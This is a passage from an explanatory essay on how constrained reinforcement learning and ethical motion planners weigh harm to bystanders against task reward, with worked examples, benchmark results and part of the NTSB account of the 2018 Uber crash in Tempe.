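None of the five represents a person, although gremlins come closest because the robot has to keep out of their way. Some objects do not count at all, such as a vase in one of the easier tasks that the robot can hit without any cost.

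The software reports a separate cost for each kind of element, so a researcher could give gremlins a stricter limit than pillars. It also reports a combined cost, the only one Ray and colleagues used in their experiments. The combined cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction, "regardless of source", and 0 otherwise. A step in which the robot hits both a gremlin and a vase has the same cost as one in which it strays into a circle. The limit was 25 per run of 1,000 steps, or one unsafe step in forty.

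They tested PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs; PPO-Lagrangian, the same algorithm with a multiplier; and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update. The table shows average results across 18 environments as percentages of PPO's.

| Measure | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 78.4% | 24% | 100% |
| Cost above the limit | 59.3% | 2.6% | 100% |
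| Average cost over all of training | 64.6% | 24.5% | 100% |

PPO-Lagrangian came close to keeping the limit but gave up three quarters of the reward, and with Doggo it earned none. CPO earned much more but broke the limit in almost every environment. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that the figures do not show each one's best performance. Still, such large losses of reward give an owner a strong reason to ask for looser limits, and a combined cost does not show whose harm a looser limit will allow.

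### Two policies under one limit

An invented example shows what can go wrong when falls and contacts share a limit. A company can choose between two policies for its delivery robot. The figures are for 1,000 trips, each on-time delivery earns one point of reward, and no fall coincides with a contact.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot falls | 20 | 4 |
| Pedestrian contacts | 4 | 18 |
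| Total unsafe events | 24 | 22 |
| Deliveries on time | 900 | 970 |

Policy A avoids people by using the edge of the pavement, where it often tips over. Policy B stays in the middle and pushes past people. A single limit of 25 unsafe events allows both, and B is chosen because it earns more. B even looks slightly safer, because its 16 fewer falls offset its 14 additional contacts with pedestrians. The company saves on repairs, but pedestrians are bumped more often.

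With separate limits of 25 falls and 5 contacts, only A is allowed.

A designer might hope to get the same result from a single limit by giving contacts more weight. If a contact counts as w falls, A is within the limit when

20 + 4w ≤ 25, so w ≤ 1.25

and B is over it when

4 + 18w > 25, so w > 1.17 (more exactly, 7/6)

Only a weight in that narrow range allows A and excludes B. With a seemingly modest weight of 2 for pedestrians, the totals are 28 for A and 40 for B, and the robot has no permitted policy.

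The designer could raise the limit along with the weight. With a weight of 10, A scores 60 and B scores 184, so a limit of 60 would allow A and rule out B. But it would also allow a policy with no falls and six contacts, which the separate limits forbid. Any shared limit allows the robot to do more harm to others if it does less damage to itself.

Separate limits also determine how much weight the agent gives a contact. If the company mixes the policies and uses B on a share q of trips, contacts per thousand trips are 4 + 14q, so a limit of 5 allows q = 1/14. Raising the limit by one contact would let the company use B on another fourteenth of its trips and make 70/14 = 5 more deliveries on time. The multiplier for contacts is therefore 5, which means the agent weighs touching a pedestrian the same as five late meals. The multiplier for falls is zero because the robot has about 19 falls and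 the limit is 25.

### Whether newer benchmarks still pool harms

Safety-Gymnasium, the direct successor of Safety Gym, still pools harms into a single cost. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define the problem with any number of costs, each with its own limit, but report their experiments under a single cost limit of 25. The software's guide, *Basic Usage*, shows the environment returning one cost number after each step. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully integrated constraints related to people, which they consider paramount where humans and machines work together.

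Several 2026 benchmarks follow the same pattern. Each task in *CRAX* has one cost and a limit of 25. In one task, a two-legged robot walks along a path with forbidden patches, and the cost is the sum of a term for stepping into a patch and a term for falling over. If the patches represented people's feet, the sum would combine damage to the robot with harm to others, just as in the invented example. *OmniPiano* (2026), in which simulated hands play the piano, uses a weighted sum of its costs. Combining costs is less troubling there because excessive joint motion, motor power and collisions between the hands all affect the same party, the robot.

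MetaUrban, a simulator of city pavements, has a more worrying design. Its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* page lists a default cost of 1.0 for hitting a human, a vehicle or an object such as a traffic cone. However, the cost code shown there for one environment has branches only for vehicles and objects, so hitting a person in that environment lowers the reward but adds nothing to the cost. The documentation invites users to rewrite the function.

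Separate limits are technically feasible. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes how to learn a separate estimate for each kind of cost, using collisions and battery level as its example. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) set a separate limit on each cost component in three Safety-Gymnasium tasks that normally combine them. The results were at least as good as with the pooled limit, and the total cost stayed within 25. Three tasks are not many, but they suggest that benchmarks pool costs for convenience, not necessity.

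Another way to avoid an exchange rate is to rank the harms. *LexiSafe* (2026) minimises the most important cost, then minimises the next one among the policies that remain, and only then maximises reward. The company would have to choose A if contacts ranked first, however many falls A caused, and B if falls ranked first. Applied strictly, the ranking is too restrictive, because a robot makes the fewest contacts by never leaving its depot.

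Pooling does no damage if the limit is zero, because costs cannot be negative and a total of zero means that every part is zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero on Safety-Gymnasium tasks because it aims for policies that almost surely incur no cost. A useful policy is unlikely to meet that limit on a real pavement, so somebody has to choose a higher one. In benchmarks, the limit often reflects how hard the task is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) explains that researchers usually adjust the limit to the task so that comparisons stay informative. When its experiments used a limit of 20 for every task, rewards in two kinds of task fell close to zero for every method. Adjusting the limit to the task is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't help anyone decide how many pedestrians a robot may hit.

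### Rare and severe injuries

Even a separate limit on contacts can allow a serious injury, because the standard CMDP limits only the average. Ray and colleagues mention two alternatives. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost of a run reaches a given level. A constraint on conditional value at risk, or CVaR, limits the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 1%.

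Robots X and Y are also invented. Robot X bruises somebody on one trip in 100, and each bruise has a cost of 1. Robot Y never bruises anyone, but it breaks somebody's spine on one trip in 10,000, and each broken spine has a cost of 100.

| Measure | Robot X | Robot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per trip | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a cost of 1 or more | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance of a cost of 50 or more | 0% | 0.01% |
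| Average cost of the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost of the worst 0.1% of trips | 1 | 10 |

An expected-cost limit does not distinguish the two robots. A chance constraint with a threshold cost of 1 favours the robot that breaks spines. A threshold of 50 favours the robot that causes bruises, but the result for Y would be the same if the injury were fatal, because the constraint measures how often a run's cost reaches the threshold and not by how much it exceeds it. CVaR does account for severity, but it is the same for both robots over the worst 1 per cent of trips and differs only when the tail is narrower.

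All of these measures need a cost function that records severity. Safety Gym's yes-or-no cost would assign 1 to both a light touch and a broken spine, so the worst runs would be those with the most unsafe steps. Rare events are also hard to observe. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each finished policy over 128 runs, which is reasonable for their tasks, but a test of that length would miss Robot Y's injury almost 99 times in 100.

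Limiting harm on the worst trips is also different from limiting harm to the worst-affected people. Someone who lives next to the depot may meet the robot twenty times a day, and none of these constraints, as usually written, limits the risk to any one person.

### Breaking the limit on the way to keeping it

A multiplier normally rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the harm comes before the penalty. With policies A and B and a limit of 5 contacts per thousand trips, the multiplier might start at zero and, after each batch of 1,000 trips, rise by 0.1 for every contact above the limit. The robot prefers B until the multiplier passes 5. Each batch with B has 13 contacts above the limit and raises the multiplier by 1.3, so the robot uses B for four batches and touches 72 pedestrians, where the limit would have allowed 20. Over those four batches, the company makes 280 more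 deliveries on time and has 64 fewer falls than it would with A.

The robot then changes to A. Its 4 contacts are one below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 0.1 per batch until B becomes attractive again. In the long run the robot uses B in one batch out of fourteen and averages exactly 5 contacts, as in the mixture calculated above. Real policies change more gradually, but Ji and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods still swing around the limit more than methods that correct each update directly. Their PPO-Lagrangian starts with a multiplier of 0.001, and they note that a higher starting value makes exploration safer but may interfere with the task.

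In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a humanoid robot had to keep to a speed limit. Of the four methods whose training they analysed, three broke the cost limit during training, but all met it at the end. One method's average excess over the whole of training was larger than the limit itself. A method that also responds to how quickly the cost is changing broke the limit less than plain PPO-Lagrangian wherever either of them broke it. In two other tasks, every method broke the limit noticeably, because the agent had to find out which behaviour was unsafe before avoiding it.

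Ray and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of methods that neither reuse stored experience nor build a model of the world, because such methods must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Ray and colleagues report the average cost over training, which at least includes this harm. They concede that a very long run can bring the average down despite a bad start, but the lower average would not help a person injured in the first week.

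### Charging only for harm that the agent caused

Some collisions happen whatever the robot does. If training penalizes the robot for them, the multiplier keeps rising without improving the policy, because no policy could meet the limit. One response is to penalize the agent only for the harm it caused.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) formally defines harm, based on the common philosophical view that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The paper's example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Under either treatment, 80 per cent survive, but only the second kills patients who would have recovered on their own. Half of all patients would have recovered untreated, and the second treatment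 kills a fifth of them, or 10 per cent of all patients.

The definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, here no treatment:

harm = E[ max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome)) ]

U measures how good an outcome is for the person, and the average covers what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Benefit is the same formula with the two outcomes swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected gain in U over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. This is 0.3 − 0 for the harmless treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the other, so an agent that considers only expected outcomes is indifferent between them. To make the agent avoid harm, they subtract a weighted harm term from its objective, so that it accepts harm only for a larger benefit.

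Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, turn this idea into a constraint for reinforcement learning. Their default is a simple safe policy, such as braking as hard as possible. The calculation has four steps:

1. At each state that the agent visits, estimate the worst violation still to come under its own policy.
2. Simulate the default policy from the same state with the same chance events, such as the same slippery patch of road.
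3. Subtract the default's violation from the agent's, and count the result as zero if the default would have done as badly or worse.
4. Require the largest such excess over the run to be zero on average.

A simpler approach would let the agent cause as much harm on average as the default does. They reject it because the agent could then be reckless where braking would have been safe, and offset that by causing less harm elsewhere. CVaR has the same fault within the tail, because it averages over the worst outcomes.

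The tests involved a rover in a corridor with uncertain grip and a lorry parking its trailer. With the best version of the harm constraint, the rover caused harm in 2 per cent of runs, compared with 6 and 9 per cent under two earlier methods. The lorry caused harm in 11 per cent of runs, compared with 18 and 20 per cent under the earlier methods and 23 per cent under the simpler approach. Vaskov and colleagues also made the lorry's penalty grow with the square of its speed at impact, so more severe collisions were penalised more heavily. The obstacles did not move and no other agent took part, so the results do not show how the method would work among pedestrians.

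### What the default means for a bystander

The default determines which injuries count as the robot's doing. Suppose a woman steps out from behind a van and the robot hits her even though it brakes at once. The robot has caused no harm if the default is to brake, but it has if the default is to stay in the depot. If the default is the company's policy from last year, the answer depends on whether last year's robot would have hit her too, so fewer injuries would count against a company whose old policy was careless.

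Braking is a fair default in some respects. Vaskov and colleagues make the comparison at every state, so the harm still counts if the robot speeds up to the van and then brakes too late. Braking at some earlier moment would have saved the woman, and the harm is counted from that moment. But the comparison always begins with the robot already on the pavement. It doesn't cover whether the robot should have been there, which may be the more important question for a bystander who gains nothing from the deliveries.

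Richens and colleagues do not offer a general method for choosing the default. The longer version of *Counterfactual harm* (2022) notes that people often assume a default without saying so when they talk about harm, and that the default need not be inaction. The natural comparison may be a placebo for a medicine and standard practice for a negligent doctor. Taking the largest harm over all possible defaults would suit a cautious bystander, but Richens and colleagues find this undesirable in every example they examine.

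Richens and colleagues define harm for the user, so U describes the outcome for that person, who in the robot's case is the customer waiting for a meal. A version for bystanders would need a separate U for each of them, because adding everyone's welfare together before measuring harm would let one person's benefit cancel another's injury, as the basic caring reward does.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a different reference point, a default level of welfare instead of a default action. For a pedestrian, this could be the welfare of someone who walks home unhurt, and it would not fall because a company's earlier robots were careless. Vaskov and colleagues prefer a default action for moving machines, since in practice an engineer would have to work out the default level from the machine's possible states and movements. A braking routine is easier to specify, but it describes what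 the machine can do, and a pedestrian's claim to get home unhurt does not obviously depend on that.

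## How self-driving cars divide risk between passengers and everyone else

A self-driving car is passing between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving away from the lorry makes the car's passengers safer but puts the cyclist in more danger, and moving away from the cyclist does the reverse. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses this example to show that a car divides risk between people even on an uneventful drive. Engineers call the software that chooses the car's path a motion planner, and the car it steers the ego vehicle. In the planners that researchers have built to divide risk fairly, someone sets the weights, whereas Lagrange multipliers are learned in training. This makes it easier to see how much a cyclist's injury counts relative to a passenger's.

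### Why the same path is more dangerous for the cyclist

A planner of this kind draws up many candidate paths for the next couple of seconds, scores each one, follows the best for a tenth of a second and starts again. Part of the score is the risk to each road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = p × H

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate p from a neural network's forecast of where everyone else is going. Both parties to a collision face the same p, but they do not face the same H. To estimate H, the planner first works out how much the collision would change each party's velocity. For party A, colliding with party B, this is

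Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × the speed at which they meet

where m is mass. Suppose that the car weighs 1,500 kilograms, the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90, and they meet at 10 metres per second. The cyclist's velocity changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. If the car meets a 15-tonne lorry at the same speed, the car's velocity changes by 9.1 and the lorry's by 0.9.

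A second formula turns the change in velocity into a probability of serious injury:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records, and c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the formula separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and others not enclosed in a vehicle). The same change in velocity does more harm to a vulnerable road user, so the cyclist is worse off on both counts. But a planner that minimised only its passengers' risk would keep well clear of the lorry and give little weight to avoiding the cyclist.

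H covers only injuries to people, so a dent in the ego vehicle does not count. H does not depend on age or sex, in line with ethics committees' recommendations. It also does not depend on the number of people in a vehicle, which the car's sensors cannot determine, so a full bus counts as one road user. R covers only collisions with the ego vehicle, so it would leave out passengers who fall when their bus brakes to avoid the car, as happened in Tallinn.

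### Goodall's case for risk management

Public discussion of self-driving cars has focused on much rarer choices. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, a child runs into the road near a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its passenger.

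Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, thinks trolley problems are useful for testing intuitions, but objects that they allow only two options and make both outcomes certain. A real car might estimate a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian ahead, a 70 per cent chance that she will step out, and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear. He also points out that ordinary driving is full of ethical choices, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian. Human drivers make these choices by instinct, but once they are written into software, any small imbalance in risk will show up as crashes.

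Goodall would have engineers treat these choices as risk management, in which they multiply the magnitude of each bad event by its probability and compare the totals. He takes an example from a Google patent. A car is stuck behind a lorry that blocks its view of the traffic light, and it could move left to see better. These are the main entries in the patent's table:

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
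|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The move spoils a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The magnitudes are only illustrations, but they show that a minor harm can add more to such a sum than a severe one. Hitting a pedestrian is rated twenty times as bad as being hit by a truck, yet it contributes 1 of the 6.5 points for all the crashes combined, and the missed turn contributes more than 6.5.

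Comparing injuries with delays requires a common unit. Goodall cites the values that the US Department of Transportation used at the time, $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At those values, ten seconds of a passenger's time are worth about 3.7 cents, which would justify a roughly one in 250 million chance of killing someone. A pavement robot with the penalties that Nagahisa and colleagues used could accept a chance of one in four.

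One advantage of this approach is that investigators can look up the car's calculations after a crash and see why it acted as it did. Another is that the car can always use them to choose an action. Goodall contrasts this with a proposed system that avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. A car following those rules might respond to a likely collision with another vehicle by accelerating for a 1 per cent chance of escape, even if braking would have made the crash slow and much less severe.

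Goodall acknowledges that the calculation above ignores whether the person who gains is also the person at risk. The passenger saves ten seconds while somebody else may die. In another Google patent, a car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on one side and a small car on the other, and moves towards the small car because a crash with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, "without anyone's consent". If people on low incomes own most of the small, cheap cars, they will bear more of the risk. A car that only minimised harm would also hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, if it had to hit one of them.

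Some philosophers go further than Goodall in dismissing the trolley problem. Davnall (2019, *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*) argues that, given how tyres grip and how little the car can know, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. Roff (2018, *The folly of trolleys*) considers the engineers' choice of objectives far more important than any one-off dilemma. Keeling (2019, *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*) defends trolley cases as a guide to the ethics of these cars. The dispute makes only a limited difference to people outside the car, because somebody has to decide how one person's harm compares with another's whether the danger is a certain death or a tiny risk.

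### A planner built on five principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, of the Technical University of Munich, designed their planner to make that comparison openly. It first sorts the candidate paths by whether they are physically possible, free of expected collisions, and below a maximum acceptable risk. It allows a path above this limit only if no path below it exists, and in that case it chooses by risk alone, without weighing speed or comfort.

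In one test, the self-driving car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. With no limit on risk, its planner chose to overtake because following the scooter would have slowed the car too much. With a limit of one in ten million, the car stayed behind, although nobody had written a rule about overtaking or safe distances. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a specific limit because they think society should decide it. A United Nations framework states that automated vehicles "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk", but it doesn't specify a limit either.

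From the paths that remain, the planner chooses the one with the lowest cost. Part of the cost is for lost speed and discomfort. The rest is for risk, and for n road users it has four terms:

- Total risk: J_B = (1/n) × Σ Rᵢ, the average risk per road user.
- Equality: J_E, the average difference in risk between any two road users.
- The worst-off: J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, where γ is at least 1. This term looks only at how bad the worst injury could be and ignores how likely it is.
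- Responsibility: J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ says how far person i is to blame for the danger, from 0 up to just under 1.

The planner combines them with weights w:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

(One online version of the paper has J_B in the last place, which would cancel the first term. It is a misprint: the Geisslinger and colleagues preprint of July 2022 has J_R.)

The minus sign means that a person's risk counts for less if she helped cause it. The planner calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, for instance because he has run a red light, it assigns him some of the blame. Motor vehicles also get a small rᵢ, however well their drivers behave, because their mass and speed create most of the danger in traffic.

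Geisslinger and colleagues keep rᵢ below 1 so that everyone's safety counts. But their published formula does not ensure this, because J_B is an average and J_R is a sum. Together, the two terms give person i's risk a weight of w_B × (1/n − rᵢ). With five road users, anyone with an rᵢ above 0.2 has a negative weight, so these terms reward the planner for putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger warns against this outcome in his dissertation, where he divides J_R by n. This changes the weight to w_B × (1 − rᵢ)/n, which is positive whenever rᵢ is below 1.

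Blame is also hard to judge from a moving car. Geisslinger and colleagues mention a pedestrian who runs into the road out of carelessness and another who is running for his life. The planner cannot tell them apart.

### When the principles disagree

Geisslinger's dissertation sets out three choices in which the principles give different answers. Each concerns two people, with harm measured from 0 to 1.

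| Option A | Option B | Principles that favour A | Principles that favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0; the other is safe | Each has a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Total risk | Equality, worst-off |
| Both certainly suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1; the other is safe | Equality | Total risk, worst-off |
| One certainly suffers harm 0.6, the other 0.5 | Each has a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Worst-off | Total risk, equality |

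These look a good deal like trolley problems with probabilities attached, which is a point in Keeling's favour.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner along these lines in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they argue that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain situations. Geisslinger comes closest to answering this criticism in his dissertation, accepted in 2024. He treats the conflicts as the reason for combining the principles, since following any one of them alone sometimes leads to a choice that hardly anyone would defend.

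That is a good argument against relying on one principle, but it doesn't show how much weight each should get. A weighted sum always produces an answer by trading the principles against each other at a fixed rate. Someone who believes the worst-off should come first will not be satisfied with a sum that gives that principle a third of the weight.

To find the rate, Geisslinger ran an online survey in which 247 people made nine choices like those in the table, as outsiders to the situation. On average, their answers implied a weight of 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 per cent for the worst-off and 11.7 per cent for equality. The three principles could account for all nine answers from 80.6 per cent of the participants, compared with about 7 per cent if people had answered at random, so the principles seem to capture how most of these people think. But the participants were not a representative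 sample and their views differed widely, and Geisslinger concedes that the average is a compromise and not a consensus.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios: a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to the self-driving car itself, and a standard planner, which has no term for risk. The original paper gives all the principles equal weight and presents the results as charts. Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the comparison with the weights from the survey and reports the numbers. Each simulated collision adds H for the people involved, so the totals roughly equal the expected number of serious injuries.

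| Harm to | Ethical planner | Selfish planner | Standard planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 9.48 | 8.97 | 12.30 |
| All third parties | 5.73 | 6.57 | 16.38 |
| Vulnerable road users (included in third parties) | 1.50 | 3.41 | 7.75 |
| Total | 15.21 | 15.54 | 28.68 |

Even the selfish planner did less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the standard one, presumably because when the car avoids a collision, it protects other people as well as its passengers. The ethical planner more than halved that harm again, but increased harm to its own passengers by 0.51, or about 6 per cent.

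Geisslinger describes the result as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the ego vehicle, but harm to people in other vehicles rose by more. Subtracting the harm to vulnerable road users from the harm to all third parties gives the harm to this group, which was 3.16 under the selfish planner and 4.23 under the ethical one. The increase of 1.07 is about twice the increase for the ego vehicle's passengers. These numbers are small and may depend on a handful of crashes, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, people in other vehicles are bystanders too, and the ethical planner protected one group of bystanders partly by increasing the harm to another.

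Geisslinger also tested each principle alone. With only total risk, harm was 1.58 for vulnerable road users and 14.90 overall, almost the same as with the full planner, so the two fairness terms made little difference with these weights. Equality reduced the harm to vulnerable road users to 0.89 but raised the ego vehicle's harm to 14.74. The worst-off principle, which one would expect to protect vulnerable road users, resulted in 5.10 of harm to them, more than the selfish planner, and 27.91 overall. Because the principle ignores probability, a planner following it will accept a likely injury to avoid a slightly worse one that would almost never happen.

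Adding a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the ethical planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, with little effect on how the harm was divided. Tightening the limit to one in a million raised total harm to 12.73 instead of lowering it further, probably because the simulated traffic follows fixed tracks and never reacts, so a car that slows down to be safe may get hit from behind.

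The main weakness of the comparison is that the other traffic doesn't react. This always leaves the ego vehicle responsible for avoiding a collision, so Geisslinger and colleagues could not test the responsibility term. Many of the scenarios were also deliberately dangerous, and the planner's estimates allowed for errors in predicting other people's movements but not in sensing them. The university announced that the next step would be road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

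### Risk from the other driver's side

When a car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and then cuts in, the overtaking car's planner may rate the risk as low because it has the car's planned path. The other driver has not seen the car coming and will be surprised. Tolksdorf and colleagues conclude that a planner should estimate risk twice for every pair of road users, once from each one's perspective. They fault Geisslinger and colleagues for assuming that risk is symmetric. That criticism is only partly fair, because Geisslinger and colleagues' Munich planner does assign different harm to a car and a cyclist in the same collision, but it doesn't account for differences in how well each party can predict the other.

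Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three risk costs for a self-driving car. The egoistic cost measures the risk to the car itself, the altruistic cost measures the risk to other road users, and the collective cost is the average of the two. In Alamdari and colleagues' terms, the caring coefficients for oneself and for others are 1 and 0 for the egoistic cost, 0 and 1 for the altruistic cost, and 1 and 1 for the collective cost. In all three cases, the car also tries to keep to its route and speed.

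They ran 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from recorded traffic on an American highway. For the altruistic and collective costs, they ran each scenario three times, varying whether other road users had low, moderate or high uncertainty about what the self-driving car would do. They set these levels by hand because models that estimate them are still at an early stage.

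Compared with egoistic planning, the collective cost raised the self-driving car's own risk by about 7.5 to 8.7 per cent, lowered the risk of each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent, and did at least as well on total risk. Purely altruistic planning did worst. It put the self-driving car in considerably more danger and did not consistently bring other people's risk much below what the collective cost achieved. At T-junctions, the altruistic car was even closer to the nearest vehicle, averaging 3.6 to 4.0 metres against the egoistic car's 4.1. Giving a car's own passengers no weight is therefore not necessarily best for everyone else.

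The car also drove differently depending on how well others could predict it. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when uncertainty was low, but slowed down and waited for a wider gap when uncertainty was moderate or high. Tolksdorf and colleagues welcome this as socially acceptable driving, but it means a driver who watches the road carefully may get less room than one who doesn't.

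The percentages measure risk as the planner calculates it, not injuries, and the simulated traffic again did not react. Tolksdorf and colleagues used nearly the same severity formula for both sides, so the differences between the two estimates came mainly from uncertainty. They expect a better formula to make the risks more unequal. Four in five scenarios were T-junctions, and the examples they describe involve only vehicles, so the results may not carry over to a car passing a pedestrian.

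### Cars that people approve of and cars they would choose

Under the collective cost, passengers take on a little more risk to protect others, and they may not be willing to. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather ride in cars that protect them. Geisslinger and colleagues infer that manufacturers have a reason to build selfish planners. Which car passengers buy also affects the safety of nearby cyclists, who have no say in the choice.

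Later work gives reasons to be careful with such surveys. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that answers depend heavily on how researchers describe the dilemma and what the car can do. Only the preferences for saving more people and for saving people who obey the law held up across surveys and settings. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* adds that these dilemmas make death certain for one side or the other, unlike real traffic. The conflict between approval and self-interest may still be real, but both objections make it hard to say how strong it would be when people buy a car.

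Results from the two planners suggest that passengers would face a much milder choice than the one in the surveys. Their risk, which is usually very small, would rise by roughly 6 to 9 per cent, and in Geisslinger's simulation they were still safer than with the standard planner. Someone who refuses to buy a car that might drive into a wall to save strangers could well accept that, though this has not been tested with actual buyers.

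Passengers might not notice whether their car puts their safety ahead of other people's. Geisslinger found that selfish and ethical planners chose such similar paths that the difference was hardly visible in any single scenario and emerged only over many. This similarity makes an ethical planner easier to sell. It also makes a selfish one easier to hide, because a cyclist could not recognise it by watching the car go past.

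### What the German and European recommendations ask for

If buyers and manufacturers both have reasons to favour passengers, protection for everyone else may have to come from rules. A commission set up by the German transport ministry published an ethics code for automated driving in 2017. The code puts preventing injury to people ahead of preventing damage to property, and it forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex. It allows programming that reduces the total number of injuries but forbids offsetting one victim against another. Under the code, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not.

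In 2020, a European Commission expert group that included Bonnefon published 20 recommendations. The group treats dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management and asks for shared ethical principles because it considers no single principle enough. It also wants carmakers to make up for inequalities in vulnerability, so that pedestrians and cyclists are protected about as well as other road users.

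Geisslinger and colleagues designed their planner to follow these recommendations, and it partly does. It ignores property damage and personal features, combines several principles, and does much less harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner. But Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that these users still carry more risk than others, because a collision hurts them more.

The German rule about people who take no part in creating the risk is harder to reconcile with the planner. The planner's total-risk term adds the passengers' risk to the pedestrian's as if they all had the same stake in the journey, so putting the pedestrian in more danger lowers the total whenever it reduces the passengers' risk by a larger amount. Only the small share of responsibility assigned to every motor vehicle gives the pedestrian any advantage for not being in a car, and that share belongs to a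 term the simulations left out.

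## Testing on public roads and the people exposed to it

A car cannot learn how people behave from simulated traffic that never reacts, so companies also test their cars on public roads, among real people.

### How a fleet explores

In fleet learning, cars record what their sensors detect as they drive. When a car's software handles a situation badly, such as a power cut that has put out the traffic lights, the recording goes back to the developer, engineers change or retrain the software, and every car gets the new version. The research institute RAND explains in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) that driving software improves largely through exposure to different roads, weather and situations, so a fleet that covers more miles improves faster.

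Uber tested automated cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, until one of them killed a pedestrian in March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe and employed 254 operators to sit in them. It used the cars to test its software and collect data for improving it. The operators tagged unusual events on a tablet, and the company regularly reviewed video from the cars.

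Uber was exploring whenever it put a new version of its software, whose performance was uncertain, in charge of a car, even though none of these cars acted at random. In reinforcement learning terms, each version is a policy and each release is a trial. On any single trip, it was presumably safer to let the trained operator drive, but the company let the software drive because it wanted the data.

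Uber had also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017 to concentrate on development, so the trips had no user. Uber gained from them, and everyone at risk except its own employee was a bystander.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Just before ten at night on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's own records:

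| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Not moving, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
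| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds |

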